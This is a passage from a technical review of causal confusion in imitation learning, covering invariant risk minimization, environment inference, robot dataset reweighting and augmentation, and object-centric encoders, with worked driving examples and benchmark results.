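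Their method earned higher rewards than all the alternatives, including cloning. Adding the IRM penalty to cloning and to three other offline imitation methods generally didn't help, and it made training less stable. In tests on the pole task, removing the invariance loss did more harm than removing any other added term, so the adversary seems to matter in practice. The BeamRider test is mild, however, because the upright screen lies between the two training angles.

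They also used hospital records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, to predict when doctors would start mechanical ventilation. Each environment contained 2,000 patients. The researchers added features that matched the doctor's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 at test. The table shows accuracy in the test environment.

| Method | Alone | With the IRM penalty |
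|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.783 | 0.791 |
| RCAL | 0.790 | 0.789 |
| ValueDICE | 0.794 | 0.766 |
| EDM | 0.786 | 0.781 |
| Invariant Causal Imitation Learning | 0.855 | – |

The full method's lead is large compared with the variation between runs, which was about 0.003. But it is unclear how much of the lead comes from ignoring the planted features. Taking the opposite of one of them would give the right action 90% and 80% of the time in training but only 20% at test. Cloning still scored 78.3% at test, so it can't have relied on them heavily. The experiment also measured agreement with recorded decisions, not how patients would fare under the policy. As in the driving experiments, good agreement may not mean good performance.

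Bica and colleagues give no bound on how badly their method could do in a new environment, leaving that to future work. Much of the theory about when invariance fails concerns IRM and similar objectives for supervised learning.

### Why two environments may not be enough

Suppose the cars in both fleets also have a microphone that picks up the sound of the brakes. This second spurious cue matches the driver's action 80% of the time in fleet A and 90% in fleet B, the reverse of the lamp's rates, and the two cues err independently. Each cue alone violates the constraint. Suppose instead that the representation is the number of cues that indicate braking. When both do, the odds that the expert is braking are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 in fleet A and 4 × 9 = 36 to 1 in fleet B. When only one does, the odds are even in both fleets.

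This count satisfies the constraint exactly, even though it uses only spurious cues. It is right 85% of the time in training, compared with 75% for the camera's reading, so it ranks higher under the objective. If each cue matches only 10% of the time at deployment, the count is right 10% of the time. Adding a third fleet in which both cues match 80% of the time would make the count violate the constraint, because the odds there would be 16 to 1.

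The links balance in this example because the numbers are convenient, but with continuous cues a learner can balance them by adjusting the cues' weights. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved a general result in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* for a model in which the causes and spurious features follow normal distributions and the observation is a linear mixture of them. Let $d_e$ be the number of spurious dimensions and $E$ the number of environments. If $E > d_e$, IRM recovers the best predictor that uses only the stable features. If $E \le d_e$, a solution that also uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss. This holds even with unlimited data from each environment, apart from degenerate cases.

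A designer may have recordings from only five kitchens, but their backgrounds can differ in hundreds of ways. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for linear models that can require even more environments than the condition $E > d_e$, which requires more environments than spurious dimensions. They called their guarantee pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST had only one spurious feature, so its two environments are consistent with $E > d_e$. But in a synthetic test with ten spurious dimensions and only three environments, training with the penalty still gave more accurate estimates of the causes' weights than ordinary training did. That test was a regression problem, which the theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues doesn't cover.

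The nonlinear case looks worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the spurious features on almost all inputs like those in training but uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows, so it looks almost perfectly invariant. In an environment sufficiently different from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor learned by ordinary training, and it is wrong almost every time if the spurious links reverse. The construction proves that a small penalty doesn't guarantee a safe policy, but not that training a neural network would find this predictor, which has to switch its behavior at the edge of the training data.

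### When the penalty increases reliance on the cue

The practical penalty can also fail even with enough environments and unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues showed this with two binary features, which can again stand for the camera's reading and the lamp. The reading is now right 90% of the time in both fleets and at test. The lamp is right 80% of the time in fleet A, 75% in fleet B and 10% at test. Each policy outputs a number that should be close to 1 for braking and −1 for not braking, and the loss is half the squared error.

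| Training objective | Output: pedestrian reported, lamp on | Output: pedestrian reported, lamp off | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalty with unlimited weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The third policy relies on the lamp more than ordinary cloning does and has a higher test loss. This is possible because the penalty measures only one number per environment, the effect of scaling all the outputs together. In fleet A, the best outputs are 0.95 with the lamp on and 0.38 with it off, so the third policy is slightly too confident in the first case and too cautious in the second. These errors cancel in the gradient, as they do in fleet B, where the best outputs are 0.93 and 0.50.

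Adding any number of fleets in which the lamp is wrong less than 28% of the time would not change the result. All three policies would still brake in the same frames if they followed the sign of the output, so the damage is to their confidence. This damage would affect decisions if braking required a minimum level of confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with similar rates, the penalty's advantage over ordinary training disappeared, but the penalized networks did not do clearly worse.

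Small datasets cause another problem. In a set of three environments where the method works, changing the cues' error rates by at most half a percentage point made the version with unlimited penalty weight output zero for every input. Finite samples contain discrepancies of this size, so strict enforcement can leave no useful policy, while a weaker penalty may leave the policy relying on the spurious cue. This is a serious problem for robot learning, where each environment may have only a few dozen demonstrations. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization (2021)* reports a related failure: too little data from each environment drove the penalty close to zero although the predictor was not invariant. It proposes instead an inner training step that adapts the model to the environments.

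Kamath and colleagues also show that having many environments is not always necessary. If the inputs can take only finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly enough, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that satisfy the exact constraint everywhere. The brake sound example is one of the rare exceptions. However, the result applies to the exact constraint and true probabilities, not to the penalty and a limited set of recordings. They also mention benchmark comparisons in which ordinary training performed as well as methods designed for new environments.

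### Recovering the causes before training the policy

Another reply is to first identify the hidden variables behind the observations. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach in three stages. It first trains a generative model, using the environment labels and the quantity to predict, to recover the underlying variables up to their order and a simple rescaling of each one. It then picks out the causes with statistical tests, which use the fact that two causes of the same action become more dependent once the action is known. For example, pedestrians and red lights may be unrelated in general, but if a driver brakes and there is no pedestrian, a red light becomes more likely. Finally, it trains a predictor on the causes alone.

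Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this predictor is optimal across all the allowed environments, even when the mixing is nonlinear. This result requires more assumptions. There must be no hidden confounders, the observation must determine the underlying variables apart from noise, and those variables must follow a particular family of distributions given the label and environment. The tests for causes also need at least two causes to compare.

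The theorem also requires enough distinct combinations of label and environment. If the only actions are braking and not braking and there are $n$ underlying variables, it requires at least $n+1$ environments, so this approach can also need many. Continuous actions provide many more combinations, and Lu and colleagues note that environment labels may then be unnecessary.

In a synthetic test with nonlinear mixing, their method had a mean squared error of 28 in the new environment, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ordinary training. This was still far above its training error of 0.29. When the mixing was linear, IRM and ordinary training had almost no error, while their method's error was about 1.

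*Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf, 2022) extends the framework to policies. Lu and colleagues prove that the resulting policies generalize to unseen environments under certain assumptions about how environments change, and report better generalization than various other methods. According to Lu's doctoral thesis, *Learning Causal Representations for Generalization and Adaptation* (2022), the extension uses the structural relationships among observations, states, actions and rewards to separate out the spurious features.

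### Environments in current robot data

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning (2025)* still includes invariant representations among its main families of methods. It defines them by how features predict rewards and state changes, but demonstrations usually contain no rewards, so only part of that definition applies to cloning. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization (2025)* revises the IRM objective again, for supervised prediction.

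It can be hard to find useful environments in real robot data. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, a robot chose its task by the camera's viewpoint. The two sets of demonstrations each had their own viewpoint and instruction. Labelling these sets as environments would not rule out a policy that relies on the viewpoint, even though the split seems natural. The IRM constraint compares predictions only when the same feature value occurs in both sets, and each viewpoint occurs in only one.

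An environment classifier could use either the viewpoint or the instruction to identify which set a recording came from. To prevent this, the encoder would have to discard both, and the robot could no longer determine which task to do. To separate the two cues, the designer needs overlapping recordings, with the same instruction filmed from both positions or both instructions filmed from one position.

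## Invariance when the environments are not labelled

Pooled datasets often lack environment labels, or have labels that don't separate the cue from the cause, so some methods try to find useful groups in the data itself.

### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, first train an ordinary model, which they call the reference model, on the pooled data. They then keep it fixed and divide the data into two environments so that its predictions violate invariance as much as possible. Finally, they train a new model to be invariant across those two environments.

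In a cloning problem, let $\tilde\Phi(x_i)$ be the reference model's log-odds for frame $i$, and let $q_i(e)$ be the probability of assigning that frame to environment $e$. The second step is

$$\max_q\ \sum_e \Big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,a_i\big)\Big\|$$

This is the earlier invariance penalty, except that the groups are now chosen to make it large. With two possible actions, the penalty is largest when one group contains all the frames that the reference model gets right and the other contains all its mistakes, because more confidence would lower the loss on the first group and raise it on the second.

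Suppose the company in the earlier example has lost the labels for its two fleets of cars. A clone of the pooled data still follows the lamp (right 85% of the time) over the camera (right 75% of the time), so it makes a mistake exactly when the lamp is wrong. The inferred groups separate these mistakes from the rest of the data. The lamp is therefore always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while the camera is right 75% of the time in both. Training for invariance on this split correctly keeps the camera's reading.

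Now suppose the camera is right 90% of the time. The ordinary clone follows the camera and would drive well. But the split separates the camera's successes from its failures, and the lamp is right 85% of the time in both groups. Training for invariance therefore produces a policy that follows the lamp, and agreement with the expert at deployment falls from 90% to 10%.

The same reversal occurs in experiments. On Colored MNIST, where color is the spurious cue, Creager and colleagues reached 68.4% test accuracy with inferred environments, compared with 65.5% with the original environments and 13.8% with ordinary training. They then varied the share of wrong labels, which determines whether color or shape predicts the label better. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, ordinary training learned shape and performed well, while environment inference failed. A reference model hand-coded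 to use only color worked at every noise level, but building one requires knowing that color is the spurious cue.

The reference model doesn't have to rely on the cue completely. In Waterbirds, an image dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Environment inference raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%. It worked better with a reference model that hadn't finished training, perhaps because networks learn easy cues such as backgrounds first. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) object that someone must decide when to stop training the reference model, which in practice requires validation data with group labels. Without such data, they list a worst-group accuracy of 64.5% for environment inference.

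Their own method, XRM, trains two networks on different random halves of the data. When a network confidently mislabels an example from the other half, XRM tends to replace the example's label with that prediction, which makes both networks rely increasingly on the easy cue. The examples that either network still gets wrong under the original labels form the second environment. Worst-group accuracy with these environments averaged 80.4% on four standard datasets, compared with 80.6% with human group labels. XRM doesn't need labelled validation data, but it still assumes that the easy cue is the spurious one.

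### Two worlds with the same recordings

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that some such assumption is necessary. The argument uses two processes that generate identical pooled data, but with the roles of the cause and the spurious cue swapped. It applies to driving as follows.

In world A, the driver responds to pedestrians and the lamp is a brake light, as before. In world B, the lamp is a collision warning that the driver obeys, and pedestrians step into the road because cars brake for them. The table shows how often each feature matches the driver's action. Within each fleet, the two features' mismatches are independent.

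| | Pedestrian reported | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| World A, first fleet | 75% | 80% |
| World A, second fleet | 75% | 90% |
| World B, first fleet | 80% | 85% |
| World B, second fleet | 70% | 85% |
| Either world, fleets pooled equally | 75% | 85% |

In both worlds, both features match the action in 63.75% of the pooled frames (0.75 × 0.85), only the pedestrian matches in 11.25%, only the lamp in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Because the pooled data are the same, any learner ends up with the same policy in both worlds. If the spurious cue matches the right action only 10% of the time at deployment, a policy that follows the pedestrian is right 75% of the time in world A and 10% in world B. A policy that follows the lamp is right 10% of the time in world A and 85% in world B. More pooled data can't distinguish the two worlds, but fleet labels can, because only the lamp's accuracy varies between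 fleets in world A and only the pedestrian's does in world B.

Lin and colleagues prove that pooled data from such a process always have an alternative explanation with different causes. They also built a version of Colored MNIST in which color determines the label and shape is the spurious cue. Test accuracies were:

| Training method | Shape is the cause | Color is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5% | 80.1% |
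| Invariance penalty with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |

XRM has the same weakness. In a similar pair of tests, it scored 71% when shape was the cause and 40% when color was, while ordinary training scored 37% and 75%. Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and recommend XRM for problems where the designer wants to ignore the feature that is fastest to learn. XRM therefore suits the brake light problem, since the light is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. But a red traffic light is also easy to detect, and it does cause drivers to stop.

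### Information that can replace the labels

The designer may have weaker information than environment labels, such as the time or place of each recording, which Lin and colleagues call $Z$. Their method trains a network $\rho$ to sort examples into groups using only $Z$. The network is trained to find the groups across which the main model violates invariance most, while the main model is trained to be invariant across them.

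For this to identify the causes, $Z$ must meet two conditions. Write $x_c$ for the causes and $x_s$ for any one spurious cue. Then

$$H(a \mid x_c, \rho(Z)) = H(a \mid x_c)\ \text{ for every } \rho, \qquad H(a \mid x_s, \rho(Z)) < H(a \mid x_s)\ \text{ for some } \rho$$

The first condition requires that $Z$ add nothing to the prediction of the action once the causes are known. The second requires that, for each spurious cue, some grouping make its link to the action vary. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly requires, for linear features, that differences between environments expose every spurious component.

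The date of a recording could meet both conditions if brake lights wear out over the years while drivers respond to pedestrians as before. The driver's name would fail the first condition if some drivers brake earlier than others in the same situation. The car's deceleration would also fail it, because it reveals the action. Lin and colleagues also show that assigning each example freely to a group, as Creager's method does, can violate the first condition. For instance, separating braking frames from non-braking frames would make even the link between pedestrians and braking look unstable.

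In a simulated test, the cause matched the label in 90% of examples, while the spurious cue matched it in 99.9% of examples in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. Given the time of each example, the method reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 85.5% for training with the true environments, 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for environment inference. A harder task was to recognize smiles in face photographs where smiling correlated with gender. Here $Z$ consisted of other attributes, such as age and eyeglasses. With one attribute in $Z$, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training, but with seven it was 67.3%.

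### Making the policy ignore artificial noise

Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, bring label-free invariance to imitation learning. Their method keeps the separate encodings of state, $s=\phi(x)$, and noise, $\eta=\mu(x)$, from Invariant Causal Imitation Learning, along with a loss that makes them independent. A second loss ensures that a decoder can rebuild the observation from them, and a third replaces the environment classifier:

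$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\big\|^2$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an altered observation. To make it, the method changes the noise encoding slightly in the direction that most alters the state, decodes the result into a new observation, and repeats this several times. A limit on the size of the change keeps the noise close to its original value. Training then makes the state encoder give $x$ and $\tilde x$ nearly the same state. The approach borrows from adversarial robustness, where a model learns to withstand small changes chosen to mislead it.

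Jabri and colleagues tested the method on two pendulum-balancing tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the Atari game BeamRider. In the first three tasks, they added three spurious inputs, made by mixing real inputs with a different random matrix in each environment. In BeamRider, they rotated the screen by a different angle in each environment. The learner received 1 to 15 demonstrations across five environments and was tested in five new ones. In the paper's charts, the method earned higher average rewards than all five alternatives, two of which used environment labels. The advantage persisted on Hopper and the double pendulum with up to seven spurious inputs.

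These results come from a learner that acts in the environment during training, not from offline behavior cloning. Its reward depends on how well a second network can distinguish its behavior from the expert's. A policy that waits for the brake light would behave visibly differently from the expert, so this feedback could discourage it from relying on the light.

The method explicitly assumes that the causes behave the same way in every environment. It also depends on the spurious cue ending up in the noise encoding, which the three losses don't guarantee. Suppose the state encoding contains only the lamp and the noise encoding contains only the pedestrian. The decoder can still rebuild the image, and changing the pedestrian leaves the encoded lamp unchanged, so the invariance loss is zero. Something else, such as the imitation reward, has to put each feature in the right encoding.

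### Gaps between pooled robot datasets

Large robot datasets do come with one kind of group label, which is the source dataset of each episode. Open X-Embodiment, which researchers use to train general-purpose robot policies, combines more than 60 datasets from different laboratories. Xing and colleagues argue that this creates spurious cues because a camera view can reveal which dataset an episode came from and therefore which tasks are likely. In a simulated scene, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different sub-dataset.

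They measured this structure by using pretrained image networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers. The similarity of two such lists $u$ and $v$ is $e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}$, where $t$ controls how close they must be to count as similar. A sub-dataset's *diversity* is 1 divided by the average similarity within it, and the *disparity* is 1 divided by the average similarity between sub-datasets. Diversity was far lower than in common image datasets, and the sub-datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

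A simple model shows why this matters. Let $u$ now be a relevant factor, such as the instruction, and $v$ an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets share no values of either factor, and the factors are independent within each. The normalized mutual information between them is then

$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within both sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one instruction in each, $C=0$ and the result is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the instruction. With four equally common viewpoints and four instructions in each, $C=8$ and the result falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset, but that only narrows the instruction down to four possibilities, so a policy must use the instruction itself to choose among them.

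Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for sub-datasets that overlap. The bound reaches zero when every viewpoint and instruction occurs in both sub-datasets, which is too optimistic because the proportions also need to be similar. Suppose 90% of one laboratory's episodes use the left camera and 90% ask for a banana, while in the other laboratory both figures are 10%, and the two factors are independent within each laboratory. Every combination occurs in both laboratories, but in the pooled data the left camera is still correlated with the banana, and viewpoint and instruction have 0.32 bits of mutual information.

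The experiments support the general account. In simulation, Xing and colleagues paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and another range with another set, then swapped the pairings at test. All three policies tested, including π0, relied less on viewpoint when the ranges were wider or closer together. But more viewpoints did harm when they were tied to the task. Raising the number from two to ten, with a separate one for each task, lowered one policy's success on the swapped pairings to zero.

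### Reweighting the existing recordings

A designer could try to repair pooled data by changing how often training uses each sub-dataset. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, choose these weights automatically. They first train a reference policy on the unweighted data, then solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\alpha\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $L_i$ is the cloning loss on sub-dataset $i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. The weights increase where the new policy lags behind the reference policy. Subtracting the reference loss keeps the method from favoring data that are simply too noisy to predict.

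Policies trained with these weights on 11 sub-datasets from Open X-Embodiment outperformed those trained with uniform weights by 38% and those trained with expert-chosen weights by 32%. The training data also included 25 new demonstrations for each of three tasks, because policies trained only on the existing data failed on the researchers' robots. On another large dataset, divided by scene, reweighting made no notable difference unless the researchers also discarded much of the data.

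*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) finds the weights with a much smaller model. On 9,500 existing episodes, average success rose from 68.4% with uniform weights to 76.2%, and success in the worst of seven domains rose from 51.4% to 68.5%.

Neither paper measured reliance on spurious cues, so the gains may have other causes. Xing and colleagues suggest that *Re-Mix* works partly by favoring less fragmented sub-datasets. Hejna and colleagues instead attribute the weights to the actions in the data. In their account, one sub-dataset probably lost weight because its actions were low-quality, and another gained weight because its actions were unusually varied.

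As with the earlier clips in which nothing changed, reweighting can't supply missing combinations. In the two-fleet example, even putting all the weight on fleet B leaves the lamp right 80% of the time and the camera 75%, so a clone would still follow the lamp. Giving equal total weight to the frames where the lamp is right and those where it is wrong would make the lamp useless as a predictor, but this requires knowing about the lamp or having a reference model that follows it.

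### Editing the existing recordings

Data augmentation can create the missing combinations. Xing and colleagues generated the missing camera views in their two-camera experiment, which raised success and reduced the average score for shortcut behavior from 0.6 to 0.15. Human evaluators scored each run from 0 (no shortcut behavior) to 1 (clearly doing the wrong task).

In other experiments, each object appeared only in its own setting. The researchers used a segmentation model to find the object named in the instruction, erased it, filled in the background and pasted a different object in its place. They put the original object back elsewhere as a distractor. These edits reduced shortcut behavior in simulation and on a real robot, but the researchers did not focus on whether the robot completed the task.

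These edits require more specific knowledge than assigning a group label does. To generate new viewpoints, the designer had to know that the viewpoint was spurious, which positions to generate, and that the recorded action would still be correct from the new angle. To swap objects, the designer had to know which object the instruction referred to and where else it could plausibly be. The recorded movement must also suit the new object, which is doubtful when a watermelon replaces a banana.

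*OXE-AugE* (2025) applies augmentation to the robots in Open X-Embodiment because some robot types are much more common there than others. Xing and colleagues did not test their own edits on the full collection. They also did not identify which spurious cues a policy trained on it uses, so a designer would still have to guess which edits to make.

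## Object-centric and other structured representations

Editing recordings to break a spurious link requires a good guess about which link is spurious. An *object-centric representation* might make the guess unnecessary. It encodes a scene as separate parts, ideally one per object, instead of one list of numbers that mixes everything together. A dashboard lamp would then take up only one or two parts, and training could discourage the policy from depending too heavily on any one part.

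### The score display in Pong

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, first studied a cue that was already part of the Atari game Pong. The current score appears on the screen, but a player doesn't need it to hit the ball. They cloned an expert program with the score visible or hidden, then tested each policy on both versions of the game. Results can range from −21 to 21 and are averaged over four runs.

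| Score display during training | Result with score visible | Result with score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Hidden | 15.9 | 16.6 |

The policy trained with the score visible lost badly when the score disappeared, though part of the loss could come from the unfamiliar look of the altered images. The stronger evidence is that hiding the score during training raised the result in the ordinary game from 3.1 to 15.9.

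Hiding the score requires knowing that it is spurious. Park and colleagues' method, OREO (object-aware regularization), aims for the same benefit without that knowledge.

### Hiding look-alike regions together

OREO first trains a *vector-quantized autoencoder* on the images from the demonstrations. An encoder turns each image $x_t$ into $L$ feature vectors $h_{t,1},\dots,h_{t,L}$, one for each region of the image. The autoencoder then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook $e_1,\dots,e_K$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from these entries. The code for region $i$ is

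$$q(t,i) = \arg\min_{k}\ \|h_{t,i}-e_k\|$$

The codebook has only 512 entries, so regions that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. This requires no object labels.

The policy then trains with its own encoder $f$, which starts from the autoencoder's weights. For each training image, OREO draws a number $m_k$ for every code, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. These numbers determine which regions the policy sees:

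$$M_t = \big(m_{q(t,1)},\, m_{q(t,2)},\, \dots,\, m_{q(t,L)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OREO}} = -\log \pi\big(a_t \mid f(x_t)\odot M_t\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each region's features by that region's entry in the mask, so all regions with the same code are removed together. Apart from the mask, this is the ordinary cloning loss, and no regions are masked when the policy acts.

Park and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5, so training hides a spurious cue half the time if a single code covers all of it. If the cue is spread over three codes, training hides the whole cue only 12.5% of the time. Ordinary dropout is much worse because it blanks numbers independently, so it would completely hide a cue spread over ten numbers in only about one example in a thousand.

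A code does not correspond exactly to an object, though. If a red dashboard lamp and a red traffic light look similar enough to share a code, the mask hides both at once, so masking never forces the policy to rely on one without the other.

Suppose the pedestrian and the lamp in the simplified drive each have their own code. In a quarter of the training examples only the pedestrian is visible, so the network has to learn to recognize pedestrians. This helps if the network would otherwise have relied on the lamp because it is easier to detect. But in another quarter only the lamp is visible, which trains the network to follow the lamp. When both are visible, the most accurate policy follows the more reliable cue. With a perfect camera that is the pedestrian, but with a camera that sometimes misreads pedestrians it is still the lamp, as it was when dropout hid the lamp in half of the frames.

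OREO can therefore correct a network's tendency to rely on easy cues, but it can't resolve an ambiguity in the recordings. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't infer causes and only pushes the policy to attend to all the objects. They consider this reasonable while inferring causes from images remains an open problem.

### Atari and driving results

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games, both in their original form and with the expert's previous action drawn on the screen as a small number. The table shows the mean human-normalized score, where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. DropBlock is a form of dropout that blanks square patches of the feature map.

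| Training method | Previous action drawn on screen | Original games |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% |

When the screen showed the previous action, OREO had the best result on 15 of the 27 games, ahead of other kinds of regularization and two methods based on causal inference. It did worse than plain cloning only on Asterix (180.8 against 292.2) and Breakout (4.2 against 5.7). The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so the typical improvement was smaller than the means suggest. A few games had much larger gains, such as the racing game Enduro, where the score rose from 241.4 to 522.8.

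Drawing the previous action on the screen lowered the average performance of plain cloning by 8.8 percentage points and that of OREO by 9.3. OREO produced better policies in both conditions, but on average it did not reduce the damage from the planted cue. Park and colleagues attribute OREO's gain on the original games to natural spurious cues, such as the score in Pong. That is plausible for Pong, where OREO raised the result from 3.7 to 12.5 without anyone identifying the score as a spurious cue. This gain is most of the improvement that comes from hiding the score by hand. On other games, OREO may just be a good general defense against overfitting.

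The autoencoder is useful for grouping regions, but its features are a poor input for the policy. On eight of the games, a policy cloned from the frozen autoencoder's features had a mean score of 41.3%, compared with 70.8% for plain cloning and 100.1% for OREO. Park and colleagues think the features lack the fine detail needed to choose actions, because an autoencoder learns to rebuild whole images. OREO also lost its advantage over the other kinds of dropout with only five demonstrations, which may be too few to train the autoencoder well.

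In the CARLA driving simulator, Park and colleagues trained policies on 150 demonstrations and measured the percentage of routes completed.

| Task | Plain cloning | Dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| One turn | 43.0 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Navigation | 16.9 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 35.7 |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 30.0 |

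OREO clearly beat plain cloning, but on the two navigation tasks its lead over ordinary dropout was smaller than the spread between training runs.

Unlike many earlier methods, OREO didn't need trial runs to tune its settings, because Park and colleagues used the same defaults for every Atari game. This is a practical advantage because validation accuracy was again a poor guide to the game score.

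### Sorting a scene into slots

OREO uses its codes only to decide what to hide. Other methods give the parts themselves to the policy. The most common design is *slot attention*, which summarizes an image as a small, fixed number of vectors called slots. It usually sits on top of a pretrained image network that has already turned the image into a grid of patch features, often 196 of them. The share of patch $i$ that goes to slot $j$ is

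$$W_{ij} = \frac{\exp(M_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(M_{il})}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the patch's feature vector, $s_j$ is the slot's current vector, $k$ and $q$ are learned projections, and $D$ is their dimension. The shares of each patch sum to 1, so the slots compete for it. Each slot then updates its vector using the patches, weighted by its shares of them, and the process repeats a few times. Training requires no labels because the objective is to reconstruct the patch features from the slots with a decoder.

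Competition between slots encourages the lamp and the pedestrian to end up in separate slots, but the policy still receives both, so cloning from slots can reward following the lamp just as cloning from pixels does. Slots may still help if a change in one part of the scene leaves the other slots unchanged, and if a policy can more easily learn to ignore a whole slot than a feature mixed throughout the representation.

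*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) tested what slots add by changing only the encoder. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and bring it to a target, with both in positions absent from the 1,000 demonstrations. All encoders were frozen and used the same pretrained network, DINO. The robot succeeded 55.0% of the time with seven slots per camera, compared with 32.6% for a single summary vector per camera and 31.7% for a coarse grid of 16 patches.

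The improvement is large, but its connection to spurious cues is uncertain. The new positions came from the same random process as the training positions, so the test didn't break any link between a cue and the expert's action. Li and colleagues interpret the result as shortcut learning, but say they didn't measure what the summary vector attends to. The comparison with patches is also incomplete. The full grid of 196 patches per camera scored 1.0%, but memory limits forced that policy to use a single frame and predict a single action. Slots without information about the target's location scored 31.0%. Supplying that location added 24 percentage points, about as much as the slots themselves did.

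### Distractors, textures and lighting

A more direct test is to change irrelevant parts of the scene. Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, used behavior cloning to train policies on top of several frozen encoders, then tested them with unfamiliar objects, different surface textures or altered lighting. A follow-up by Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, revised some comparisons and added new robot experiments. The table shows the follow-up's success rates in MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

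| Encoder | Distractors | Textures | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch features | 4% | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv2, patch features | 39% | 27% | 52% |
| Theia, patch features | 65% | 28% | 48% |
| Slots on DINOv2 | 21% | 48% | 71% |
| Slots on DINOv2, trained on robot videos | 46% | 36% | 65% |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative because they share the same underlying network. Slots helped with new textures and lighting but made the policy more vulnerable to distractors, which is surprising because slots are meant to separate objects. Theia, an encoder without slots that combines knowledge from several pretrained networks, performed best with distractors. One of those networks learned to match images with text, and both papers suggest that this helps the policy ignore irrelevant patches.

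The size of slots' advantage also depends heavily on the comparison. In the 2025 paper, slots averaged 46% across the three changes and DINOv2 only 18%. In the follow-up, slots stayed at 46% but DINOv2 averaged 39%. The improvement is probably due to the follow-up's use of DINOv2's patch features throughout, chosen because they worked better than its summary vector.

On a real robot arm, slots had a clearer advantage. Across four household tasks with 50 demonstrations each, DINOv2 succeeded 6% of the time with distractors and 8% with new textures. Slots reached 27% and 29%, and slots trained on robot videos reached 37% and 44%, still well below the 56% that the same policy achieved in unchanged scenes. Theia had been the best encoder with distractors on the cheaper arm in the 2025 experiments, but on this robot it succeeded 6% of the time with distractors, the same as DINOv2.

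None of these tests used a texture or distractor that correlated with the expert's action in the demonstrations but not at evaluation. They measure how well a policy handles unfamiliar images, and a policy that does this well might still follow a familiar cue that is no longer reliable.

### Too few slots, or too many

To find out why distractors did so much harm, Chapin and colleagues examined the patches assigned to each slot. When new objects appeared, their features leaked into the slots that held the target object or the gripper. The number of slots is fixed, so when there are more objects than slots, some objects have to share a slot.

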